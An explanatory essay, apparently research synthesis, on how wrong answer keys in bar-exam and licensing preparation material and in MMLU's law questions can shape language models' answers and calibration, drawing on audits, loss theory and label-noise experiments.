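Some faults are visible, however, because the State Bar of California marked its changes to the *California Bar Exam Multiple Choice Question Exam Student Guide* in a revised version, the *California Bar Exam Multiple-Choice Question (MCQ) Exam Student Guide* (2025). In question 3, a school suspends a football player for painting "Smoke Pot!" on his jersey, and the player claims a violation of free speech. The original called him "a high school football player", and the revision specified that the high school was public. The First Amendment restricts public schools but not private ones, so the original left out a fact on which the answer depends. The flashcard that promised a right of rescission to "any Borrower" had a similar fault.

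Question 10 needed a more thorough rewrite. A suspect under arrest has asked for a lawyer. He overhears the police worrying that a child might find the missing gun, and tells them where it is. Students must decide whether a court should exclude the statement. In *Rhode Island v. Innis* (1980), a case with very similar facts, the US Supreme Court allowed the statement because the officers' conversation did not amount to interrogation. None of the original options gave that reason; the closest was that the man had spoken voluntarily. The revision added the reason that the conversation "was not intended to elicit incriminating information". This is better but still imprecise, because the *Innis* test depends mainly on what the police should have known their words would bring out, not on what they intended.

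These two changes confirm that the first version was poorly drafted. They don't show that either question had a wrong answer key, or how many of the other 48 questions were faulty.

The revision also created a problem for anyone collecting text automatically. The State Bar's website has carried both versions, so a crawler could pick up the old one too. In the marked-up version, only formatting distinguishes deleted words from inserted ones, so converting the file to plain text runs the old and new answers together. One option in question 10 then ends "by speaking to the police.man's statement involved the safety of children". A model trained on that text would be trained on a mixture of two legal reasons, only one of which the State Bar still endorsed.

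### Where the law questions in MMLU came from

Exam questions reach AI developers more directly through benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. One of the best known is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for professional exams. Professional law is the largest of its 57 subjects, with 1,534 questions in the test set.

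MMLU's auxiliary training set for professional law, which is separate from the test, includes past bar exam questions released by the National Conference of Bar Examiners, according to *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025). While checking MMLU for errors, Gema, Leang and colleagues found that its accounting questions come mainly from the financial accounting section of the US exam for certified public accountants (*Are We Done with MMLU?*, 2024). They describe the benchmark's original documentation as thin, which makes many mistakes hard to trace.

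For that audit, 14 experts examined 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, 5,700 in total. They checked, in order, whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option was the one marked correct. Where possible, they found the original source and compared the answers. The set of labelled questions is called MMLU-Redux.

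The percentages for all subjects below are estimates for the whole test, weighted by subject size. The other columns are counts out of 100.

| Fault | All subjects | Professional law | Professional accounting | International law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Several correct options | 1.54% | 11 | 0 | 3 |
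| Wrong key | 1.42% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Any fault | 6.49% | 18 | 6 | 5 |

Professional law questions in MMLU were faulty at nearly three times the overall rate. At that rate, the subject would account for roughly 30% of MMLU's faulty questions, though it has only 11% of all questions.

Most of the faulty law questions had more than one defensible answer, which was also the most common problem in the medical reviews. Gema and colleagues note that the questions assume US law but don't always specify the jurisdiction. They add that legal principles are open to interpretation, so there is often no definitive answer. The 18% figure therefore depends a good deal on the reviewers' judgment. The researchers measured reviewer agreement in five subjects, but not in law.

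Wrong answer keys were much rarer, at 2 in 100 questions. That is close to the average for the whole benchmark, but the sample is so small that the true share in professional law could be anywhere from under 1% to about 7%. This figure is more relevant than the 18% to whether models learn false rules, because a question with two right answers may still mark a true statement of law as correct.

In accounting, by contrast, the most common fault was a question with no correct option, and the reviewers blamed some minor issues on badly copied numbers. In one example, the marked answer is $242,000 but the correct calculation gives $241,843. A model that learned this answer would be slightly wrong about one number but would not have learned a false accounting rule.

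Some of the benchmark's errors were introduced by the people who compiled it. In electrical engineering, they copied two answers incorrectly from a website. Other errors came from the source, as in formal logic, where the website had wrong answers. The original web pages would contain only the second kind of error, so a model trained on them would not be exposed to the first. Copying mistakes are also more likely to be random, whereas an author who misunderstands a rule will tend to repeat the same mistake. The overall rate of 6.49% combines both kinds, so it cannot be used as an error rate for exam preparation material on the web.

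### Other regulated fields

None of these audits gives an error rate for preparation material in real estate, insurance, securities, mortgage lending or tax. MMLU's accounting questions come closest, since they are based on a licensing exam. The reviewers found no wrong answer keys in that sample of 100, although the true rate could be as high as about 3%. They also considered the questions high quality, and it is hard to assume the same of anonymous flashcards.

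For mortgage lending and securities, the evidence is even weaker. EstatePass's conflicting answers on rescission show that wrong answer keys exist, and CertFuel's complaint about copied flashcards suggests that they can spread. Neither example comes from a random sample. A proper audit would draw questions at random from many sites and have at least two specialists check each key and rationale against the law in force. If about 2% of keys were wrong, measuring that rate to within one percentage point would take roughly 750 questions.

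### From a faulty question to a model's answer

It is harder to find out whether any particular model learned from this material. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* warns only that developers may have trained models on the historical bar questions, because those questions are in MMLU's auxiliary set. Training on them would not necessarily do harm, since they come from the official examiners and the answer keys may well be right, at least for the law at the time.

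The same benchmark tests whether a system can find a passage that supports the correct answer to a legal question. For some questions, the reference passages come from explanations in a 2013 workbook by Barbri, a bar-preparation company. If one of those explanations was wrong or out of date, a system would still earn credit for finding it. The researchers did not release that part of the dataset, so their copy of the explanations is unlikely to have spread.

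Gema and colleagues found a possible sign that models had memorised some of MMLU's faulty questions. Models should do worse on questions with wrong answer keys, because a correct answer will often be marked wrong. In professional law and formal logic, however, some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. In professional law, five of the ten models compared scored lower once the faulty questions were excluded, including GPT-4, which fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

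For law, this is weak evidence of memorisation. Only 18 questions were faulty, and 11 of them had several correct options, so a model could often give the marked answer from ordinary legal knowledge. Even proof of memorisation would show only that a model had been exposed to a question and retained its answer. The model might reproduce the wrong letter when given the exam's wording, yet state the rule correctly when a client describes the same problem in different words. The memorised letter also would not show whether the model had become more confident about the rule.

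## What theory predicts when training text is wrong

Suppose 70% of the web pages that answer the invented rescission question give the wrong deadline, Tuesday, and the other 30% give the right one, Monday. The rule developers use to score predictions in pretraining determines which probabilities a model should learn from those pages.

### Why a model reproduces the frequencies in its text

The score is the log loss, also called cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. A high probability on the right continuation costs almost nothing, while a very low one costs a lot. If the model gives Tuesday a probability of q and Monday the rest, its average loss over the pages is:

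L(q) = −0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

| Probability of Tuesday | Loss on a Tuesday page | Loss on a Monday page | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

The average loss L is lowest at q = 0.70, the only point where its slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero. Raising q further adds more loss on Monday pages than it removes on Tuesday pages. With more than two answers, the loss is again lowest when each answer's probability equals its share of the text.

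This formula has no term for whether a page states the law correctly, so a correct page counts for no more than a wrong one. A flashcard copied to a hundred sites counts a hundred times unless the developer removes the duplicates.

The resulting model is calibrated to its corpus, the text it learned from. It gives Tuesday 70% confidence, and Tuesday is the answer on 70% of the pages. But the legal answer is always Monday, so the model is 70% confident in an answer that is never correct. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves a related result, that when labels are corrupted evenly at random, probabilities that fit the corrupted labels are not calibrated to the clean ones.

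Outdated pages work the same way. After an annual change in the Truth in Lending exemption threshold, a model should remain more likely to give the old figure until more training pages contain the new figure than the old one, unless a date in the question or on the page distinguishes them.

### Random and systematic errors

The share of wrong answers in a corpus is not enough to predict a model's accuracy or calibration. For example, two corpora could each cover 100 topics, with the same number of pages on every topic, four options per question, and 20% of the answers wrong.

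One corpus has random errors. On every topic, 80% of the pages give the right answer and the rest are spread evenly over the three wrong options, at about 6.7% each. The other corpus has systematic errors. Its pages all give the right answer on 80 of the topics, and on each of the other 20 they all give the same wrong answer.

| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the text | 20% | 20% |
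| Probability of the model's top answer | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy of the top answer | 100% | 80% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −20 points | +20 points |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Random errors make the model underconfident but leave its top answers correct, because the right answer is still the most common one in the training text on every topic. Systematic errors make it overconfident and wrong on one topic in five. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the same in both cases because it doesn't show the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a tester should also report whether confidence was too high or too low.

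Monitoring the training loss would not help either, because the more harmful corpus can have the lower loss and so look cleaner. The loss can fall to zero on the systematic corpus, which is perfectly predictable, but it can't go below 0.72 on the random corpus.

The difference in accuracy arises only when the model gives its most probable answer. If it instead sampled answers according to their probabilities, it would be right 80% of the time with either corpus.

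The error rate in training data at which a model's top answer becomes wrong depends on how the errors are distributed across the wrong options. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives the general condition that the right answer must remain the most common label for each question. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) puts the limit at (K − 1)/K for K options, or 75% for four, if the errors are spread evenly over all the wrong options. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) shows that the limit depends on how many wrong options the errors fall on. If they all fall on one option, the limit is 50%.

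The Saturday mistake belongs to this last case, because everyone who leaves out Saturday gets Tuesday. If 60% of the pages were wrong but the errors were evenly spread, Monday would still lead with 40%, against 20% for each wrong answer. With the Saturday mistake, Tuesday would lead by 60% to 40%.

A small experiment is consistent with the prediction for random errors. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports results for a model that chooses among fixed options, trained with different shares of corrupted labels. With clean labels, the model's average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 20% of the labels corrupted evenly, it was 12.3 points below. At 10% corruption, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.4%, almost the same as the clean model's 7.0%, although the model had gone from overconfident to underconfident.

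When the researchers swapped 20% of the labels between easily confused options, the model was again underconfident, by 7.2 points. That also fits the theory, because the right label was still in the majority. However, they ran each noise level only once. They also adjusted the model's confidence using data with the same corrupted labels, which may explain part of the shift.

The two-corpus example assumes that the model has enough capacity and training to reach the lowest possible loss, that there are many pages on each topic, and that nothing on a page indicates whether it is reliable. It also assumes that the model learns each topic separately, so correct text about one rule cannot fix an error about another.

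It is unrealistic to suppose that all the training text on rescission makes the same error, since Regulation Z and the CFPB's explanations are on the web. This is more plausible for a narrow rule that hardly anyone discusses outside exam preparation. A model is therefore most likely to be confidently wrong about rules that little other text covers, even if the exam material on them is no worse than average.

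### How an average hides the harm

The ECE can hide a narrow fault, as in the earlier example of ten rescission questions, and correcting a model's confidence can hide it completely. Suppose a model answers 100 regulatory questions, each with 0.9 confidence. It gets 81 of the first 90 right but gets the other ten wrong because they depend on a rule that its training text misstates. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 9 points overall and 90 points on those ten.

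A developer might mistake the 9-point ECE for mild general overconfidence and lower every confidence to 81%, which would bring the ECE to zero. But the model would still have 81% confidence in ten wrong answers and would now be underconfident on the other 90 questions.

Random errors elsewhere can hide the problem even without such a correction. Suppose that on 90 topics, 10% of the pages have random errors, while on ten other topics, 90% of the pages repeat the same mistake. Given one question per topic, a frequency-matching model answers all 100 with 0.9 confidence and gets the 90 right and the ten wrong. Its ECE is zero because its underconfidence on the 90 topics offsets its overconfidence on the ten.

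### Errors from correct text

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining leads to errors even when every page of the training text is correct, so a wrong answer does not prove that the text was wrong.

Their proof links writing answers to judging them. Take a collection of statements, half of them valid and half plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can be used to sort them, by accepting a statement if the model's probability for it is above a set threshold. If this sorting often fails, the model must also produce errors when it generates text:

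error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid responses / possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the share of the training text that lies above the threshold with the share of the model's own output that does. Pretraining should make δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would reduce the loss. The ratio in the middle is also small when there are many possible wrong answers, such as the 364 wrong dates for a birthday.

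Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's from anyone else's. Kalai and colleagues show that for arbitrary facts like these, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This share matters because it is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out altogether.

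Like birthdays, some regulatory details can't be inferred from a general rule. The federal rule, for example, doesn't imply that Massachusetts allows four years for rescission rather than five, and probably few pages mention that limit. A model could get it wrong even if its training data contained no faulty exam material.

The pattern of a model's wrong answers can suggest their cause. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Such variation is what we should expect from a calibrated model with no information, which should spread its probability over many dates. A model trained on a repeated false rule should instead keep giving the same wrong answer. Consistency is not conclusive evidence of such training, however, because a model might also keep giving a wrong answer, such as "Tuesday", after learning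 from correct pages that business days usually exclude Saturday.

The proofs assume error-free training text, so they give no estimate of the extra harm from wrong pages. Kalai and colleagues expect faulty text to raise the error rate, and they note that later training reduces some copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Later training is probably less effective against a mistake about business days that few people have noticed.

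### Why scoring rewards guessing

Later training also affects whether a model admits uncertainty. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a blind guess among four options then earns 0.25 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers who use these scores to choose between models therefore favor models that guess when unsure.

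Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. At a threshold of 0.75, the deduction is three points. If a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the answer "Tuesday", its expected score from answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2 points, so it should abstain. At a threshold of 0.5, the deduction is one point and the expected score is 0.4, so it should answer.

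The follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested how scoring affects whether a simple safeguard looks worthwhile. Four leading models of late 2025 each answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. For OpenAI's GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. The safer version would therefore score worse on ordinary accuracy. When the prompt explained how abstaining would be scored, the safeguard improved all four models' scores.

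Neither remedy would do much about a systematic error, because both depend on the model's uncertainty showing up in its probabilities, and a consistently wrong corpus removes that uncertainty. If all the training pages give Tuesday, the model's confidence is close to 1, so no reasonable penalty would make it abstain, and its two answers would agree.

### Calibration over meanings

The calculations so far treat each answer as a single option, but a model can express the same deadline in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025) examines whether calibration extends to the meaning of an answer. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example,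 among questions where the largest group holds 70% of the samples, that group's answer should be right 70% of the time.

Their explanation starts from how training reduces loss. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but only 60% accuracy. Lowering the probability of its favoured answers on those questions would reduce the loss, so training should already have made that change if it was easy to learn. The explanation builds on *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), which shows that a model is calibrated if simple adjustments to its predictions could not reduce the loss much further, even if its loss is not the lowest possible.

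A language model has to begin the adjustment with the first word of its answer. It can learn to do this easily only if its internal state already contains enough information to predict what the finished answer will mean. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. Their account of when training finds these adjustments is partly conjecture.

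The evidence for the overall prediction is strong. In more than 650 evaluations on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, nearly all base models (models with pretraining only) were well calibrated when they answered directly. This held for small and large models, and for short answers and full sentences.

Preference training can break this calibration. It adjusts a model towards answers that people or other models rate more highly, and its objective does not reward matching frequencies. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The base version and one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a third that also had preference training. Many of the other preference-trained models were overconfident too.

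In the rescission example, suppose a grader rewards Tuesday 70% of the time and Monday 30%. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions earns a reward 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always answers Tuesday earns it 70% of the time. Training for reward therefore turns a 70% majority into near-certainty. If the grader applied the law correctly, the same training would favour Monday.

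*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports this kind of collapse after later training. A model asked to produce answers in specified proportions gave the same answer in over 94% of calls for each mixed target.

Step-by-step reasoning breaks calibration for a different reason. On a hard problem, the final answer depends on reasoning that the model has not yet generated, so its starting state does not contain enough information to predict the answer. Base models that reasoned through school mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others. We cannot assume that the most common answer will be right when the model has learned a false legal rule. If most samples start from "Saturday is not a business day", most will reach the wrong answer, Tuesday,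 even if they count carefully.

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory applies only to questions whose correct answers resemble the training text. They name TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a case where they would expect different behaviour. Questions about a rule that exam pages usually get wrong are another. The theory is therefore consistent with a base model being well calibrated on trivia and mathematics but confidently wrong about rescission.

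### Where frequency matching may fail

Real models only roughly match the frequencies in their training text. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (*Where Knowledge Collides*, 2026) tested an even split by training four small models on biographies of invented people. The biographies of 1,000 of these people came in two versions, each naming a different university or employer. GPT-2 XL gave the two versions average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the other three models were also close to even.

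But the two probabilities added up to 0.69 to 0.85, depending on the model, whereas perfect matching would give 1. Models trained on a single version gave that version a probability of 0.60 to 0.66. The top answer also depended on the prompt's wording. Across five phrasings, each answer ranked first at least once for 49% to 69% of the people. A test with only one phrasing of a question about rescission could therefore miss a false rule that another phrasing would bring out.

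*The One-Word Census* (2026) found a larger departure from frequency matching when it asked 105 models for one-word examples of 96 categories. The most popular answer in a category averaged 63% of responses, while matching word frequencies would have given it 12%. For vegetables, 92% of the answers were "carrot", although "potato" is the more common word. This is weak evidence against frequency matching, because a word's overall frequency differs from how often people give it as an example of a vegetable. Later training may also have concentrated the answers.

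With legal text too, a model's prediction depends on how often an answer follows text like the prompt, rather than its share of the whole web. A model could learn to predict "Tuesday" on flashcards and "Monday" on a regulator's pages. It may also give some sources more weight than others.

Models may also favour correct answers when right and wrong versions are equally common. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) attributes such a preference to the fact that errors that follow no rule are harder to learn than a correct rule that works every time. That would offer little protection against the Saturday mistake, because "skip weekends" is also a simple rule that gives a predictable answer for every signing day.

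## Experiments with contradictory text and wrong labels

Frequency matching is hard to test on ordinary web text because nobody knows exactly how often each claim appears there. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov avoided this problem by generating training text in which each mathematics problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would split its probability evenly between the two solutions.

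### Mathematics problems with two solutions

Each training set contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. In one version, every wrong solution had a random error, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In another, all wrong solutions to the same type of problem followed one false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. Krestnikov trained models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers) from scratch on this text, so they had no other source of mathematical knowledge.

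The main measure is the aggregate share. It compares the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

Half of the solutions to each problem are correct, so a model that matches frequencies gives half of its probability to the correct one, however many different wrong solutions there are. A share of 50% therefore means the model has no preference between correct and wrong solutions.

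Researchers more often compare the correct solution with a single wrong one, which exaggerates the model's preference for the correct one. For example, a model might have learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but not which of ten possible errors a given problem received. It would then give the correct solution a probability of 0.50 and each wrong one 0.05. The correct solution is ten times as probable as any single wrong one, even though the model has only matched the frequencies in its training data and gives the wrong solutions the same total probability as the correct one.

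The choice of measure made a large difference for the 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors:

| Measure | Result | Points above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution against all possible wrong ones (aggregate share) | 59.0% | 9.0 |
| Correct solution against the one wrong solution in the text | 77.6% | 27.6 |
| Pairs in which the correct solution scored higher | 87.4% | 37.4 |

The models therefore had a modest preference for correct solutions over random errors. It was about the same, at 59.4%, on a separately generated set of problems. The preference persisted with four random errors for every correct solution, where frequency matching would give 20% and the models scored 36%.

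The smaller models' aggregate shares on the main text were 19% to 44%, below the no-preference line, but this does not mean they favoured errors. A 3.5-million-parameter model that had seen only correct solutions to a related set of problems still gave about a third of its probability to wrong ones, because it had not learned the arithmetic well. On the separately generated problems, the preference for correct solutions was already visible at 12 million parameters.

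### A false rule that is always the same

The preference disappeared when the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule. The 86-million-parameter models gave the correct solution a share of 48.8%, and the smaller ones gave it 43.5% to 46.4%. Most of the shortfall below 50% came from length, because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter on average and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were 46.7% to 49.3%.

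Krestnikov found the same with ordinary prose. The experiment used a set of Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced every name in half of them by a fixed substitution, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models assigned the original paragraph a higher probability than the altered one in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the models favored whichever kind of solution was more common in the training data. The smallest models rated the false solution higher in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. A pairwise comparison is fair here because the rule produces only one wrong solution.

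The kind of error also affected the models' own solutions. Half of the solutions in each set of training text were wrong, but the 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of problems correctly, compared with 35.5% for those trained on a consistent false rule. Frequency matching predicts this pattern for a model's top answer.

One consistent rule did not fit this pattern. It added a fixed number to the result of the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. The correct solution's share against this rule was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference, so it is still unclear which features of a false rule matter.

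### When the model can predict the error

A further experiment varied how easily a model could predict which error it would see. Each multiplication problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and the training text used one of them. In one version, the choice was random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined it, which a model can learn. These models were larger, and Krestnikov tested them on new problems. The figures are aggregate shares for the correct answer:

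| How the text chose the wrong answer | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By one consistent false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By the last digit of one number | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was 48% to 49%. Predictable errors therefore removed the correct answer's advantage at every size tested.

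The low share of 43% to 45% might mean that the models were less sure of the correct answer. The details do not support reading it as a preference for the false one. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer was almost twice as likely as the particular wrong answer that the digit selected. The published figures imply that the two had about 43% and 24% of the probability, with the remaining third spread over wrong answers that the text would not have used for that problem. Krestnikov's results cannot confirm that the models were only less sure, because the saved results contain only ratios of probabilities and the trained models no longer exist. The two versions of the text also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at multiplication.

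Krestnikov has also withdrawn three claims from the paper's first version. The most important was that models filter out a false system more strongly when it is more complicated. The evidence was that replacing one false rule with two raised the correct solution's success in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%. But its aggregate share barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the second rule had only split the wrong answers' probability, as in the example with ten errors. The other two claims were that consistent errors do better than correct solutions, which was an effect of length, and that the preference for correct solutions appears at every model size. The paper now presents the idea that models favour truth because it is easier to compress only as a possible interpretation of the results.

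### What this implies for the Saturday mistake

Krestnikov's main results suggest that a correct rule has little or no advantage over a consistent mistake, such as leaving Saturday out of the count. If half of the relevant pages left it out, a model's answers for the borrower who signs on a Thursday should be split roughly evenly between Monday and Tuesday. If a clear majority left it out, the model would usually answer Tuesday.

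The outcome could be better because the exception is unexplained. Like the rule that added a fixed number, skipping Saturday corrupts one step and leaves the rest of the calculation correct. If right and wrong pages were equally common, an advantage of five or six points would tip the model towards Monday, but it would probably not overcome a clear majority of wrong pages.

This is an inference from small models and generated mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models.

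### Where conflicting facts show up in a model

Contradictory text should at least make a model less certain. The biography study by Pham and colleagues, in which invented people had two different universities or employers, shows where in the model this uncertainty arises. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and researchers can use a technique called the logit lens to estimate which word the model would predict next if it stopped at a given layer.

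Pham and colleagues compared a GPT-2 XL model trained on both versions of each conflicting biography with a copy trained on only one version. Uncertainty fell at the same pace in both models until layer 40 of 48. After that, it kept falling towards zero in the copy but rose in the model trained on both versions. The other three models they tested showed the same pattern.

The copy became certain about employers that do not exist because its training data contained no conflicting version of the biography. Whether the biography was true had no effect on this certainty. A model trained only on the Saturday mistake would likewise have no internal conflict for a tester to find.

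The models also retained both versions after choosing one. Amplifying the components most closely associated with the other version switched the answer in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. For real-world facts, the figure was 48% to 78%. Correct pages may therefore outweigh a false rule without removing it from the model.

### Wrong labels in a decision model

Classification experiments offer more direct evidence on calibration, because each example has a label that researchers can corrupt at a known rate. The most recent study is *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, by Khan and Misri of Intel. Their model, Laya, takes a short message and a question with fixed options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. It outputs a probability for each option and generates no text. The part that processes the message has about 395 million parameters.

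Khan and Misri fine-tuned Laya on up to 2,818 examples, which covered support topics, hardware failures, urgency and similar decisions. A language model had written each message to fit a particular answer. It then answered the message without seeing the intended answer, and the example was kept only if the two answers matched. The researchers tested Laya on 1,065 new examples from the same source, with unaltered labels.

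Two kinds of noise corrupted the training labels. Random noise replaced a label with any of the wrong options. Confusable noise always replaced a given label with the same wrong option, the one that models trained on clean labels ranked highest. For example, it relabeled login questions as password questions.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
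| Clean | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 points |
| 10% random noise | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 points |
| 20% random noise | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 points |
| 40% random noise | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 points |
| 20% confusable noise | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 points |

Noise lowered confidence much faster than it lowered accuracy. When 40% of its training labels were wrong, the model still answered 78% of the test questions correctly, but its average confidence was only 54%.

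Confusable noise reduced accuracy by more than twice as much as random noise did at the same rate, and it left the model less underconfident. Both differences are in the direction theory predicts for errors that agree with one another. Khan and Misri did not test a case where the false answer was in the majority.

Laya's training program also rescales confidence to fit a held-back part of the training examples, which alone could explain much of the underconfidence. If 20% of those labels are wrong, a model that answers correctly 83.5% of the time will match only about 67% of them. The program would push average confidence towards 67%, whatever the model had learned. Frequency matching during training predicts almost the same number, so the observed 71% doesn't show which explanation is right.

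A developer who knows the error rate can avoid this side effect. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a method that estimates the true accuracy within each confidence group from the noisy labels and calibrates against that estimate. It needs only the average rate of wrong labels in each group. But the method assumes that wrong labels are spread evenly over the other options, which is not true of the Saturday mistake.

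Other studies found the same loss of confidence without Laya's adjustment. Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, trained image classifiers on photographs in 100 categories. The classifier was overconfident when trained on clean labels and underconfident when each label had a 30% chance of being corrupted. When some categories had noisier labels than others, the classifier tended to be underconfident on the noisy categories and overconfident on the clean ones.

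*ProSelfLC* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2022) reports that severe label noise leaves a network's confidence far below its accuracy early in training, before it starts to fit the wrong labels. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) reports that a simple classifier of handwritten digits became less certain and less accurate as the share of randomly assigned labels rose from zero to 5%.

### How wrong labels can produce overconfidence

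Label noise can instead make a network overconfident. *Dirichlet-Based Prediction Calibration for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) found that a network trained on photographs in ten categories, with random label noise at a rate of 50%, had much higher confidence than accuracy.

The difference is probably due to how long training continues. Zhao and colleagues attribute the underconfidence in their experiment to stopping early. The network trained on noisy labels reached its best validation accuracy after 61 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 172 for clean labels. After 61 epochs, it had not fitted every training label. Once a network fits them all, it can reduce its loss further just by making its scores more extreme, which pushes its confidence towards 100% on both training examples and new ones.

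Networks learn wrong labels if training goes on long enough. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that they first predict the true labels, even for many mislabeled examples, and later memorize the wrong ones. In *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, Olmin and Lindsten trained networks on images of handwritten digits with up to half of the labels subject to noise. Within 500 epochs, the networks reproduced nearly all their training labels, including the wrong ones. Their accuracy on clean test images fell as training continued.

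Olmin and Lindsten tracked only accuracy in that experiment, but a theorem in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) shows how memorization affects calibration. A network that has fully memorized one label per example has a confidence of 1 everywhere, so its ECE equals one minus its accuracy, and all of that error is overconfidence.

Laya provides some evidence on repeated passes over the training data, but only with clean labels. With 143 training examples, going from 4 epochs to 54 raised the ECE from 6.7% to 20.6%, and with 564 examples, going from 4 to 20 raised it from 5.3% to 13.1%. Accuracy rose by about two points in both cases, which is within the normal variation between runs. All the runs with noisy labels used four epochs, and Khan and Misri did not check whether the model had memorized the wrong labels.

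Memorization is therefore a plausible explanation, but these experiments do not prove it. The network that became overconfident with noisy labels was trained with DivideMix, which uses the model's own predictions to select and correct labels. This could reinforce the model's early predictions and make it overconfident without ordinary memorization. A cleaner test would be to train a network on noisy labels with a standard method until it memorized them, measuring calibration throughout.

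Whether memorization makes a network certain also depends on whether similar examples have different labels. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) considers a group of near-identical examples with mixed labels. A network that memorizes all of them reproduces the mixture in its predictions, which is again frequency matching.

This suggests that isolated errors in exam material are more likely to cause overconfidence in fine-tuning than in pretraining. A miskeyed question that appears once in a small fine-tuning set has no conflicting copy, and each extra pass makes the model more certain of the wrong answer. In pretraining, a flashcard copied to many sites could have a similar effect if every copy has the same wrong key. A model can also become certain of a consistent false rule by learning the pattern, without memorizing individual questions.

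### Small amounts of misinformation

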